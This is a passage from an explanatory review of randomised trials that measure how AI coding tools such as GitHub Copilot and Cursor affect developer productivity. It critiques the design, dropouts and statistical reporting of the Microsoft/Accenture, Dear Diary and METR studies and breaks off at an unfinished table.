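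The trials could not show whether developers got better at using Copilot with practice. The difference-in-differences estimate for pull requests rises from 2% in the first three months of use to 11% afterwards, which looks like learning. But the experimental estimate is 32% for both periods, with standard errors of about 20 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish learning from no learning or a gradual loss of interest.

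### Whether the code got worse

Cui and colleagues could not read the code, so they looked for indirect measures of its quality in the companies' records. Before the trial, an average of 60% of the reviewers of a pull request at Microsoft approved it. Copilot raised this rate by about 10%, or six percentage points, a statistically significant increase. The effects on comments, conflicts with other people's changes and the time before merging were too uncertain to interpret.

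This is mildly reassuring, but the analysis skips weeks in which a developer submits nothing, because those weeks have no approval rate. If Copilot led people to submit small, easy changes in weeks when they would otherwise have submitted none, the approval rate would rise without any improvement in the code they would have written anyway.

At Accenture, developers who used Copilot ran 92% more builds, but the share that succeeded fell by 17%, from roughly 51% to 42%. Both changes were statistically significant. At Microsoft the success rate hardly changed. Cui and colleagues think some developers may have been coding by trial and error, accepting a suggestion and then building the program to see whether it worked. If so, the failures are partly harmless, because developers can fix the errors before anyone else encounters them. Failed builds still take time, but the researchers did not measure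 how much.

GitHub's own account of a randomised trial at Accenture, *Research* (2024), had reported an 84% increase in successful builds and presented it as a sign of better code. But the number of successful builds can rise while the success rate falls. Suppose a group of developers used to run 100 builds, of which 51 succeeded. Using the estimates from Cui and colleagues, with Copilot they would run about 192, of which 81 would succeed. Successes would rise by 59%, but failures would more than double, from 49 to 111.

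GitHub also reports that pull requests rose by 8.69% and that a larger share of them passed review. It doesn't give the trial's dates or size, so it could be describing either of the two trials at Accenture. The 8.69% matches the upper end of the range that *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI* gives for Accenture, but GitHub omits the paper's warning that the estimates were "not very precise".

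### Newer and more senior developers

Only Microsoft supplied data on its developers' length of service and seniority. Cui and colleagues split the developers at the median length of service, which was between two and four years. By the end of the data period, 81.6% of the newer half had tried Copilot, compared with 72.1% of the longer-serving half, and the newer developers were also more likely to keep using it. Among those who used it, pull requests rose by 39% in the newer half and 13% in the longer-serving half. The split by seniority looks similar, with gains of 40% for junior developers and 7% for senior ones.

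The abstract describes these greater gains as notable, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and p = 0.13). Commits and builds show the same pattern, although this is weaker support than it seems, because a developer who submits more pull requests will nearly always make more commits.

When developers are split into quarters by tenure, the newest quarter gained 59% and the longest-serving quarter lost 5%. There is no such trend when they are split by past productivity. The least productive quarter gained 15%, the next quarter 53%, the next 31% and the most productive 18%. If Copilot mainly helped weaker programmers, the least productive quarter should have gained the most. Perhaps Copilot helped people more when they were new to Microsoft's code, but the estimates are so noisy that the tenure pattern could also be due to chance.

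The effect of access seems to give firmer support. It was 15% for newer developers and −5% for longer-serving ones, a clearly significant difference. But low take-up among experienced staff could shrink their effect towards zero but couldn't make it negative, so either Copilot made some of them less productive or something else lowered the estimate. New employees usually produce more as they settle in, and part of that growth could appear as an effect of Copilot in a model that assumes the same week-by-week trend for everyone. By chance, the treatment group also had a higher share of junior people than the control group, 61% against 55%. It is plausible that newcomers gained more from an autocomplete tool, and earlier research found the same tendency among customer support staff, but these trials are weak evidence for it.

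### Can pull requests multiply without more work?

A developer can raise the number of pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues reply that an organisation's habits determine how much work goes into a pull request, so the typical size should stay roughly the same during a trial. They add that each pull request has to pass a series of checks, so splitting work creates extra work. At Microsoft, each one triggers automatic builds and tests, and then at least one colleague must approve it. At Accenture, each one changes a client's live software and has to pass several stages of review.

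The reply is convincing about deliberate splitting but less convincing about a change of habit. Someone who used to finish a whole feature before submitting it might, with Copilot, submit the first part by lunchtime. That breaks no rule, and each piece would pass review more easily. The higher approval rate at Microsoft is consistent with smaller pull requests, but also with better ones.

Commits provide a rough test of whether developers were doing more work or splitting it into smaller pull requests. If they were doing more work of the same kind, commits should rise about as much as pull requests. At Microsoft, pull requests rose by 27% and commits by 18%. At Accenture, pull requests rose by 18% while commits fell by 4%. These estimates suggest fewer commits per pull request at both companies, which is consistent with some splitting. But the standard errors are between 11 and 22 percentage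 points, so the results are also consistent with no splitting. The number of files in each pull request would be a better test. The researchers counted these files at Microsoft to calculate conflicts per file, but they do not report whether Copilot changed the count.

Heilman and colleagues tried something similar with later data from more than 16,000 Microsoft engineers, covering February to December 2025. They sorted pull requests into those that touched one file, two to six files, or seven or more. If engineers were splitting their work, heavy use of Copilot should go with many more small pull requests and only a few more large ones, but they found the reverse. Compared with weeks in which they did not use Copilot, engineers completed 11% more pull requests touching seven or more files in weeks of light use, 47% more in weeks of moderate use and 70% more in weeks of heavy use, for similar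 hours of coding.

That is the best evidence against the splitting objection, but it does not settle what happened in 2022 and 2023, because Heilman and colleagues did not randomise anything and the tool had changed. Unlike an autocomplete that finishes the current line, Copilot by 2025 could edit several files at once on request, so a pull request that touched seven files no longer needed as much work from the engineer.

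Even if every extra pull request contained real work, the companies may not have finished much more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), by two members of the original team and a colleague, covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, again without random assignment. Developers who adopted autocomplete wrote 228% more lines of code and made 36% more commits, but published only 10% more releases, the packaged versions that users can install. People still have to review, combine and test the code, and autocomplete does not speed up those steps. Pull requests come between commits and releases, so a 26% rise in them would fit this pattern, and the companies' output of usable software would then have risen by less.

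## A three-week diary trial at a large software company

The trials that Cui and colleagues analysed recorded what developers submitted, but not what they thought of Copilot or why they used it on some days but not others. In the summer of 2023, Jenna Butler and three co-authors ran a much smaller trial to find out. They posted the results in 2024 and published them in April 2025 as *Dear Diary*. They don't name the company, though three of the four worked at Microsoft.

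The company had offered GitHub Copilot free to its engineers for about a year, but about half of those who joined the study had never used it. The most common reason was that they were too busy. Another 6% said they didn't want to pay for it.

Engineers who already used Copilot kept using it as usual. The researchers randomly assigned the others either to start using it or to avoid all generative AI coding tools for three weeks. (A newsletter summary, *How do AI coding tools actually change developer work?*, describes all three groups as randomly assigned, but existing users can't be assigned at random.) The researchers messaged the engineers every day, asking them to describe their work, rate their energy and productivity from 1 to 5, and explain how they had used AI. The control group instead explained how they might have used it. The researchers also collected telemetry covering the trial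 and the six weeks before it, and repeated their opening survey of attitudes at the end.

### From 10,000 engineers to 64

The researchers approached 10,000 randomly chosen engineers, and 337 completed the opening survey. Of these, 269 agreed to take part, and 228 remained after the researchers removed people in countries where they could not run the study. The final analysis covers the 106 who wrote at least one diary, completed the closing survey and followed their instructions. Because 42 of them already used Copilot, the randomised comparison has only 64 people, 35 with Copilot and 29 without.

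The losses before random assignment affect who the results apply to. The people who answered the survey about AI coding tools probably had stronger opinions about them than the 97% who ignored it. Most of the final participants were also experienced, with 11 of the 64 below senior level, so the trial provides little evidence about junior engineers.

Losses after random assignment are more serious because they can make the comparison unfair. The engineers submitted 1,235 diaries, an average of 8.37 per writer, so about 148 of the 228 wrote any and about 80 wrote none. Another 42 wrote diaries but skipped the closing survey or broke the rules. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, recommends that researchers report how many people they assigned to each group and how many they analysed. *Dear Diary* reports only the number analysed in each group,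 so readers can't tell how many people each group lost.

The researchers used blocked randomisation so that the groups would start out similar. They sorted engineers by gender and by how far they agreed with the statements "I like AI coding tools" and "I trust AI coding tools", then assigned people at random within each set of similar engineers. If eight men liked the tools but didn't trust them, for example, four would get Copilot and four would not. Tossing a coin for each person could easily have put most of the enthusiasts in one group.

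Blocking can't keep the groups balanced once people drop out. By the end, 10 of the 35 people in the treatment group were women, compared with 3 of the 29 in the control group. If the blocking worked, both groups began with about the same number of women, so the control group must have lost most of its women. The researchers acknowledge that their exclusions upset the balance. Gender may have little effect on how much code someone writes, but unmeasured traits could have become just as uneven.

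### Dropping the people who broke the rules

A quarter of the control group admitted trying AI tools during the three weeks, and a quarter of the treatment group never used them. Leaving these people out would produce one group that used AI and one that didn't, but it could also bias the comparison, because following the rules meant something different in each group. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* warns that, for this reason, the people who comply in one group are unlikely to be comparable with those who comply in the other. An engineer with little code to write could easily go three weeks without opening Copilot, while an engineer in the control group with a lot of tedious code to write would have been more tempted to try an AI tool. The groups broke the rules at the same rate, but *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline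 for planning trials, points out that bias can also arise when groups break them for different reasons.

Suppose Copilot makes no difference to anyone's output, and the treatment and control groups each have 40 engineers: ten keen ones who merge 14 pull requests each in three weeks, 20 who merge 10 each, and ten who rarely code and merge 6 each. In the treatment group, the ten who rarely code never open Copilot, so the researchers drop them, and the other 30 average 11.3 pull requests. In the control group, the ten keen engineers try AI anyway, so the researchers drop them, and the other 30 average 8.7. The treatment group now appears to merge 31% more.

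The researchers compared each group's telemetry with its own earlier record, which removes lasting differences between the groups but not temporary ones. An engineer who was on call or on holiday would write less code than usual and have no reason to open Copilot. Dropping that person from the treatment group while keeping a similar person in the control group makes Copilot look better than it is. If some engineers ignored Copilot because they were rushing to finish a large piece of work, dropping them would make it look worse, and nobody knows which kind of engineer was more common.

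The Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs that began in the 1960s, shows how much compliers can differ from other participants. Men who regularly took their placebo had a five-year survival rate 10.9 percentage points higher than men who did not. The pills contained no drug, so the men who took them were probably healthier or more careful to begin with. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, removed most of the gap by adjusting for 39 characteristics of the men and for changes in their health during the trial. The diary trial's researchers had far less information about each engineer and made no such adjustment.

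The researchers could have kept everyone in their assigned group and estimated the effect of access. With 75% of one group using AI and 25% of the other, the effect of access would be about half the effect of use, so a trial would need about four times as many people to detect it. But they could have avoided many of the losses, at least in the telemetry, because everyone in the study, including the people who never wrote a diary, had agreed to share records that the company was already collecting.

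### More liking but no more trust

In the treatment group, average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. Agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Both changes were highly significant. Agreement that the tools generate correct code rose only from 2.71 to 3.0 (p = 0.051), and trust did not change significantly.

These tests compare the treatment group's answers with its own earlier ones, not with the control group's. Bland and Altman (2011) call this approach "biased and invalid" in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*. Suppose both groups change by the same amount and each test has an even chance of detecting the change. Half the time, one test will be significant and the other won't, which will look like an effect of the treatment.

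The treatment group's average agreement with "I possess a unique set of technical skills" rose significantly, from 4.22 to 4.46. But the control group's average also rose, from 4.23 to 4.46, so Copilot probably wasn't the cause. Without a control group, the researchers might have concluded that Copilot made engineers more confident.

The researchers found no significant change in how much the control group liked the tools, but they don't give that group's averages or compare the two groups directly. A rise of 0.89 points is large, and many of the people who used Copilot probably came to like it more. But the average leaves out people who never tried it, so it overstates how much handing out licences would change opinions across a company.

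The diaries suggest why people could like Copilot without trusting it more. One engineer called its suggestions "deceivingly smart" because they were nearly right but missed something basic. Another found that it had copied an identifier from elsewhere in a file instead of creating a new one, and decided that checking its work would cancel out the time saved. But some engineers found even wrong suggestions useful because they prompted a different approach. Many also used Copilot instead of searching the web, which few had expected to do.

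The researchers sorted 99 written answers into 129 comments, 84% of which were positive. Their statement that 84% of participants reported positive changes in their daily work is misleading, because someone who mentioned three benefits could be counted three times.

### What the telemetry could have detected

None of the six telemetry measures showed a significant effect. The table gives the researchers' estimates, with a final column calculated from their p-values.

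| Measure | Estimated effect | p-value | Reported power | Power implied by the p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | −89.9 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Pull requests | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Hours a pull request stayed open | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Development minutes | −21.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| Email minutes | −7.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| Build minutes | −52.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.06 |

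A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. The researchers give no confidence intervals, but their p-values allow a rough calculation. For development time, an estimate of −21.1 minutes with a p-value of 0.6 implies a standard error of about 40 minutes, and so a 95% confidence interval from about 100 minutes less to about 60 minutes more. The researchers don't state whether these minutes are per day, per week or over some other period, so it is hard to judge how large the changes would be.

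This imprecision is unsurprising in a trial of 64 people. A simple comparison between groups of 35 and 29 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance of one person's output from the average). If the standard deviation were as large as average output, Copilot would have to raise output by about 70% for the comparison to have that chance of detecting the effect. Adjusting for each engineer's earlier output makes the comparison more precise, but Cui and colleagues did this with far more developers at Microsoft and still got a very imprecise estimate.

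Four of the reported power figures are 1.0, but the researchers don't state which effect size they used to calculate them. Power depends on that size, so the figures don't show that the trial was almost certain to detect an effect if there was one.

They may have used the effects they observed. In that case, the power follows directly from the p-value, as Schmidt (2025) explains in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*. The calculation is

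$$\text{observed power} = \Phi(z - 1.96) + \Phi(-z - 1.96)$$

where $z$ is the size of the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $x$. For development time, $z$ is about 0.52, so the power is about 0.08. A p-value of exactly 0.05 gives a power of 50%, and larger p-values give less. A power of 1.0 is therefore impossible for any of these results.

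The researchers may instead have chosen an effect size separately. For development time, the trial would have at least 95% power only if the true effect were about 145 minutes or more, seven times the estimate. It would still fail to detect an effect a third that size nearly 80% of the time. Without knowing the effect size, readers can't use these power figures as evidence that Copilot did nothing. Even a correct calculation of observed power would add no information, because it only restates the p-value. Schmidt recommends looking at the confidence interval, which shows how large an effect the data allow.

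The treatment and control groups already differed on several measures before the trial, and the researchers treat this as support for the assumption that the groups would have changed in parallel without Copilot. Difference-in-differences allows for such differences, but they are not evidence that the trends were parallel. The researchers could have done at least a rough check of the assumption by comparing how the groups changed over the six weeks before the trial.

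### Days without coding

Engineers in the treatment group and existing users reported using AI in only 56% of their diaries. When they didn't use it, they often had no code to write. One wrote, "Did not get a chance to do any coding today", and added that this wasn't unusual. Others were in meetings, planning a design, or editing configuration files that Copilot handled badly. The researchers cite an earlier finding that developers spend 18% of their time coding on a good day and 11% on a bad one.

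Even if engineers spent 18% of their working time coding, used AI for 56% of that coding and did that part a fifth quicker, they would save only about 2% of their working time. The real saving could be higher, since people are more likely to use AI on days when they code a lot, but a trial of 64 people would still have little chance of detecting it.

The researchers also suspect that three weeks was too short for people to learn the tool. They point to a survey, also described by Jaffe and colleagues, in which office workers who had used Microsoft 365 Copilot for more than ten weeks reported greater benefits than those who had used it for three to six. This is weak evidence that benefits grow with practice, because the survey compared different people, and those who got little from Copilot may have stopped using it before ten weeks. The researchers suggest that future trials last six months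 to a year. That would give people more time to learn, but it would also give the control group more time to start using AI, as a quarter of this trial's control group did within three weeks.

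## METR's first trial: experienced developers took longer with AI

With 64 engineers, the diary trial could have detected only a very large effect on output. METR got a more precise answer from 16 developers by randomising tasks instead of people. Between February and June 2025, each developer could use AI on some tasks but not on others. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

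METR (2025) says a top priority is tracking whether AI tools speed up AI research itself. It wanted to know how much the tools helped skilled people on difficult, real software, more than it wanted to help companies decide whether to buy licences.

METR looked for experienced contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Fifty-one people filled in a survey, and METR invited about 20 who knew their project well and had time to take part. It later stopped collecting work from three, two because their projects had paused and one because of widespread cheating. The remaining 16 worked on projects such as scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the Haskell programming language. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old. The developers averaged five years and 1,500 commits on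 them. METR paid them $150 an hour.

### A coin flip for each task

Each developer listed real work they wanted to do on their project, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and broke it into tasks of two hours or less where possible. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without. METR then flipped a simulated coin to decide whether they could use AI on the task. (It randomised 25 early tasks by a different method, and leaving them out makes the slowdown 20%.) The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

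On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. METR gave most of them a subscription to Cursor and basic training in its coding agent. They mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use any generative AI, including autocomplete, but could still search the web. For every task, they submitted a pull request, made any changes the reviewer asked for, and reported how long they had spent before and after the review.

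Because the developer had already defined the task, splitting the work into more pull requests did not count as higher output. If AI led someone to submit three pull requests instead of one, or to write 500 lines where 200 would do, the trial still measured the time until the task was finished.

Developers could still do more within a task than they had planned. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). One said he probably wouldn't have put so much effort into getting the Python tooling right without AI. If AI tasks took longer because developers did extra useful work, the 19% slowdown would overstate the loss in productivity. But developers who said AI had enlarged their tasks slowed down less than those who said it hadn't. If extra work explained the slowdown, they would be expected to slow down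 more.

Randomising tasks rather than developers also makes the estimate much more precise. Suppose developers' usual speeds differ by about 30%. If METR had given AI to eight developers and withheld it from the other eight, the two groups' average speeds would typically have differed by about 15% by chance, however many tasks each developer did. When each developer works both with and without AI, a slow developer contributes slow tasks to both sides. Random assignment didn't split everyone's tasks evenly (one developer completed 12 with AI and 5 without), but the developers' forecasts help correct for that, because slower developers can forecast longer times.

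A weakness of the design is that tasks can affect one another. A developer might learn something with AI that speeds up a later task without it. Developers also chose the order of their tasks after learning the results of the coin flips, so they could have done the no-AI tasks first, while fresh. No developer told the researchers about saving the AI tasks for when they were tired, but the researchers couldn't rule it out.

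### From task times to 19%

Some tasks took minutes and others took hours, so a simple comparison of averages would be noisy. Becker and colleagues instead compared tasks that developers had expected to take about the same time. They fitted this equation:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta \, \text{AI}_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

$T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, and $F_i$ is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. $\text{AI}_i$, set by a coin flip, is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 if not. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\delta$ describe how forecasts relate to actual times, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the task's log time that the other terms don't account for. $\beta$ is the difference in log time between a task where AI was allowed and a task with the same forecast where it was not.

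Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so going from 20 minutes to 24 counts as much as going from 200 to 240. To turn $\beta$ back into a percentage, the researchers calculated

$$S = e^{\beta} - 1$$

The reported 19% increase in task time implies a $\beta$ of about 0.174, since $e^{0.174}$ is 1.19. The standard error was about 0.079. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval for $\beta$ of about 0.02 to 0.33, which means tasks took between 2% and 39% longer.

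Without the adjustment for forecasts, the tasks with AI took 34% longer. By chance, AI was assigned to slightly harder tasks, which developers expected to take an average of 116 minutes without it, compared with 106 for the others. Scaling for that difference alone would reduce the 34% to about 22%. The adjustment was safe because developers made their forecasts before each coin flip, so the result could not have influenced them.

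The 19% slowdown is the effect of having access to AI, since developers could choose not to use it. In the analysed screen recordings, developers prompted no AI model in 16% of the tasks where AI was allowed, and they used AI in 3 of the 54 tasks (about 6%) where it was not. Dividing 19% by the 78-percentage-point difference in use (84% minus 6%) gives an effect of use of roughly 24%. But developers had AI autocomplete running during the vast majority of tasks where AI was allowed. If that counts as use, the effects of access and use are almost the same.

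### What people expected

Before the trial ended, METR asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered most of them up to $50 for accuracy. After the trial, it asked the developers how much AI had changed the time they took. The table shows each answer as the time a task would take with AI if it took 100 minutes without it.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time | A 100-minute task with AI |
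|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 minutes |

Even after doing the work themselves, the developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Their forecasts were still partly right. Tasks they expected to take longer generally did, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They also had some idea of which tasks suited AI. It did not slow them down on the one-third of tasks where they expected it to save the most time, and the slowdown grew as the predicted savings shrank. But for all kinds of tasks, they overestimated how much AI would help.

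METR considers this gap between perceived and measured speed a more robust finding than the slowdown itself. The confidence interval starts at 2% longer, so the true effect could easily be close to zero, but even zero would be far from the 20% saving developers perceived. METR thought about playing down the slowdown in its publicity because it expected people to read too much into it. It decided to state the measured effect clearly, partly because the result was in tension with its own earlier work on the growing abilities of AI agents.

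A company that surveys its developers about time saved could therefore hear that AI sped them up when it had slowed them down. But the freelancers in the trial by Peng and colleagues underestimated how much Copilot had helped them. METR's developers may have overestimated their speed because the work felt easier with AI. Some said that AI tasks took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Others noticed no difference in effort, so this is at best a partial explanation.

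### Where the time went

Developers recorded their screens as they worked. The researchers labelled 143 hours of these recordings, 29% of all the time spent, noting what the developer was doing to within about ten seconds. They dropped recordings that were broken, involved cheating or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported. This left 84 hours covering 74 tasks, 44 of them with AI.

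With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting took about 4%. Together, that would be about 15 minutes of a 119-minute task, excluding time spent writing prompts. They were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time.

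The recordings make it more plausible that AI could slow developers down overall, because they show the new chores that came with using it. They can't show how long each task would have taken without AI. They also over-represent short tasks, because the researchers labelled the shorter recordings first to get through more of them.

### Five likely causes

Becker and colleagues listed 20 possible explanations for the slowdown in the first version of their paper. The revised version adds a 21st, which is that developers who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to take part. The researchers found evidence for five of the explanations, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the rest. They warn that the trial was too small to test so many explanations properly, so the evidence for the five is only suggestive.

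The first of the five is over-optimism. The developers believed that AI was saving them a fifth of their time, so they had no reason to stop using it, although they were free to. If they had noticed that it was slowing them down, they could have stopped, which in principle would have kept the average effect close to zero at worst. Over-optimism therefore explains why the slowdown persisted better than it explains what took the extra time.

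Another likely cause is that the developers knew their projects well. For tasks in the second half of the trial, they rated in advance their experience with that type of work and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them down more on tasks where they had a lot of experience or needed little reference material. Their comments fit this pattern. One had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a developer saves or shares changes) and thought a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said no agent could do better than him on a specialised part of the code that he maintained.

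The size and complexity of the projects probably also contributed to the slowdown. Developers described agents that edited unrelated parts of a file, and one complained that on a large reorganisation of the code, AI had introduced "as many errors as it fixed". The evidence for this cause is weaker because it comes mainly from such comments. Nearly all the projects were large, so the trial had no set of small ones for comparison.

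The AI's output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's code suggestions. All of them reported having to modify AI code, and 56% said they often made major changes. Three-quarters read every line of AI code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and solved it himself.

METR found a similar problem when it let agents work alone. Its *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, on which agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as written. The code lacked adequate tests, broke formatting rules or was generally of poor quality. A maintainer who asked an agent for help would have had to fix these problems before submitting the code, or have a reviewer point them out.

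The last likely cause is that much of the knowledge needed was never written down. One developer compared AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where in the code to make a change. Another knew that a particular line had to stay because it handled an odd case from an older version, and said this sort of thing was very hard to convey to the model.

The effects of familiarity, project size and unwritten knowledge are hard to separate. An old, large project accumulates conventions that only its long-standing developers know, which makes those developers fast and AI less useful. If that is the main reason for the slowdown, the same tools could well have saved time for a newcomer or on a small new program. The Google trial is consistent with this explanation, since its engineers worked with unfamiliar code and probably finished sooner with AI, although the tools and the task also differed.

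### Could the trial have caused the slowdown?

Unfamiliarity with Cursor, which many readers suspected was the cause, doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who had not. Leaving out each developer's first few AI tasks, up to the first eight, also made little difference. The experts had predicted large time savings even though METR had told them that only 25% of the developers, rather than 44%, had used Cursor.

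The researchers saw no improvement over the first 50 hours of using Cursor. This is decent evidence that developers don't learn to work faster with it in a few days, but little evidence about whether they would after months. Only one developer was known to have more than 50 hours of experience. He was about 25% faster with AI, which critics took as a sign that practice helps. After publication, a second developer said that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and adding his tasks moves the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero, but two developers are too few to show whether practice helps.

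Developers reported their own times, and Becker and colleagues checked these reports against the lengths of the screen recordings. For the same set of tasks, the reports gave a slowdown of 24% and the recordings 25%. Although developers badly misjudged the effect of AI, reporting a time only required them to keep track of it, not to imagine how long the task would otherwise have taken. Any bias in the reports would probably have favoured AI, because developers thought it was making them faster.

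The developers also knew when they could use AI, which is unavoidable in a trial of this kind. Some said they used it more than was sensible because they were in an experiment. Those who said they were experimenting with AI, or using it as much as possible, slowed down somewhat more than those who used it normally, but the groups were too small for a reliable comparison. Hourly pay gave developers no reason to hurry, with or without AI. It would exaggerate the slowdown only if AI gave them more opportunities to dawdle, for example while they waited for an answer. METR decided against paying a bonus for each finished task because developers might then have lowered their standards or split up their work.

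Unfinished tasks may have biased the result more subtly. Developers dropped 24 tasks, including 11 that turned out to be too hard. If they gave up on hard tasks more readily when they couldn't use AI, the remaining no-AI tasks would be easier and AI would look slower than it was. Adjusting for the forecasts wouldn't fully correct this, because developers hadn't foreseen how hard these tasks would be. The final split of 136 AI-allowed tasks to 110 no-AI tasks is compatible with a few such losses, though a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. The developers said they hadn't dropped tasks because of the AI rule, and the researchers reviewed the dropped tasks and found no sign that they had. Developers also failed to complete 13 tasks they had promised to finish, but those who finished everything still took 21% longer when AI was allowed.

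Twenty-seven tasks had not been through review by the end of the trial, so the researchers filled in the average time that developers spent on changes after review. They also tested an extreme assumption, adding an hour to each of these tasks in one group and nothing in the other. The slowdown was 23% when they added the hour to tasks where AI was allowed, and 14% when they added it to tasks where AI was not allowed.

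The trial still had only 16 developers, whatever these checks show. Twelve of them were slower with AI and four were faster. If AI made no difference, at least 12 out of 16 would come out slower about 4% of the time. The main confidence interval accounts for chance in how tasks were assigned, but not in which developers took part. When the researchers allowed for both, one method gave much the same interval and another gave a somewhat wider one. The original interval starts at only 2%, so it wouldn't have to widen much to include zero. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that AI slowed these developers down on these tasks, and weaker evidence about other maintainers of large projects.

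### Two developers' accounts

Ruben Bloom, a developer in the trial, works on the code of the discussion site LessWrong. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, he writes that he had often lost time when using AI by opening social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it finished, but that he was more conscientious during the trial. He had also spent time repeatedly correcting the same small breaches of coding conventions, which he could have avoided by writing standing instructions for the model.

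His account also shows how developers' choices shaped the list of tasks. He kept back work that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI, as well as large, open-ended projects that were hard to describe as a neat task. He suspected AI might have helped more with these. Randomisation makes the comparison fair for the tasks developers submitted, but the trial didn't measure AI's effect on the tasks they held back.

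Bloom thought it plausible that AI had slowed him down in early 2025, and said the result had made him less confident in his own sense of speed. He had completed too few tasks for his individual estimate to show whether it had. The interval ran from taking 200% longer with AI to taking 40% less time.

The same caution applies to Quentin Anthony, who had the best result of the 16 developers and took 38% less time with AI. Someone in any group of 16 will have the best result, and with estimates this noisy, his may owe more to luck than to his working habits. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) reports his explanation that people treat AI models "more like a magic bullet" than a tool and keep prompting because the answer always seems close. He set limits on how long he would spend with a model, started new chats often and picked different models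 for different jobs. This is sensible advice, and it fits the story of the developer who lost an hour before starting again.

### Tools from early 2025

Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, using models that were then among the best available. They already used Cursor's agent on 55% of the AI tasks, but they generally supervised it closely and worked on one thing at a time. Becker and colleagues said at the time that more reliable models, or better ways of using the same ones, could speed up the same developers on the same projects.

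Bloom already found newer models far more capable when the paper came out in July, and thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result as current three months later. In February 2026, METR (2026) wrote that the tools of late 2025 had probably sped up open-source developers, although its second trial provided only very weak evidence of how much.

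## METR's second trial: developers would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, a month after publishing the first. By then, more open-source developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and METR wanted to know whether its result still held. Ten of the original 16 developers returned, and METR recruited another 47 from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and supplied data on more than 800 tasks.

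As before, a random draw decided whether developers could use AI on each task. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results and explained why they didn't trust them. The table shows how much more or less time tasks took when developers could use AI.

| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
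|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR's post reports "a speedup of -18%" for returning developers, meaning that tasks took an estimated 18% less time. The phrase is easy to misread, since a negative speedup would normally be a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the original developers' estimate as "essentially unchanged", although it had moved from 19% more time to 18% less. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, corrects posts that overstated the result by claiming METR had found an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from ten people, and its interval includes zero.

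If AI's effect had stayed the same and the two trials' estimates were independent, a gap this large between them would arise only about 2% of the time. But newer tools are not the only possible explanation, because the later figure leaves out six of the original developers, and the ten who returned were working on different tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models "cause material acceleration", which is a stronger claim than these intervals justify.

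### Missing people and missing tasks

Agents had made working without AI much less attractive. More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without it. One member of the original group felt torn between helping with the research and using AI.

Developers who did join could choose which tasks to submit. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had held some tasks back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer, who avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20, said, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

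Because developers held these tasks back before the random draw, the comparison is still fair for the tasks they submitted. The trouble is that the submitted tasks may be the ones where AI helps least. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves 5 minutes on six of them and 60 minutes on the other four. The measured saving then depends on which tasks the developer submits:

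| Tasks submitted | Average time with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|
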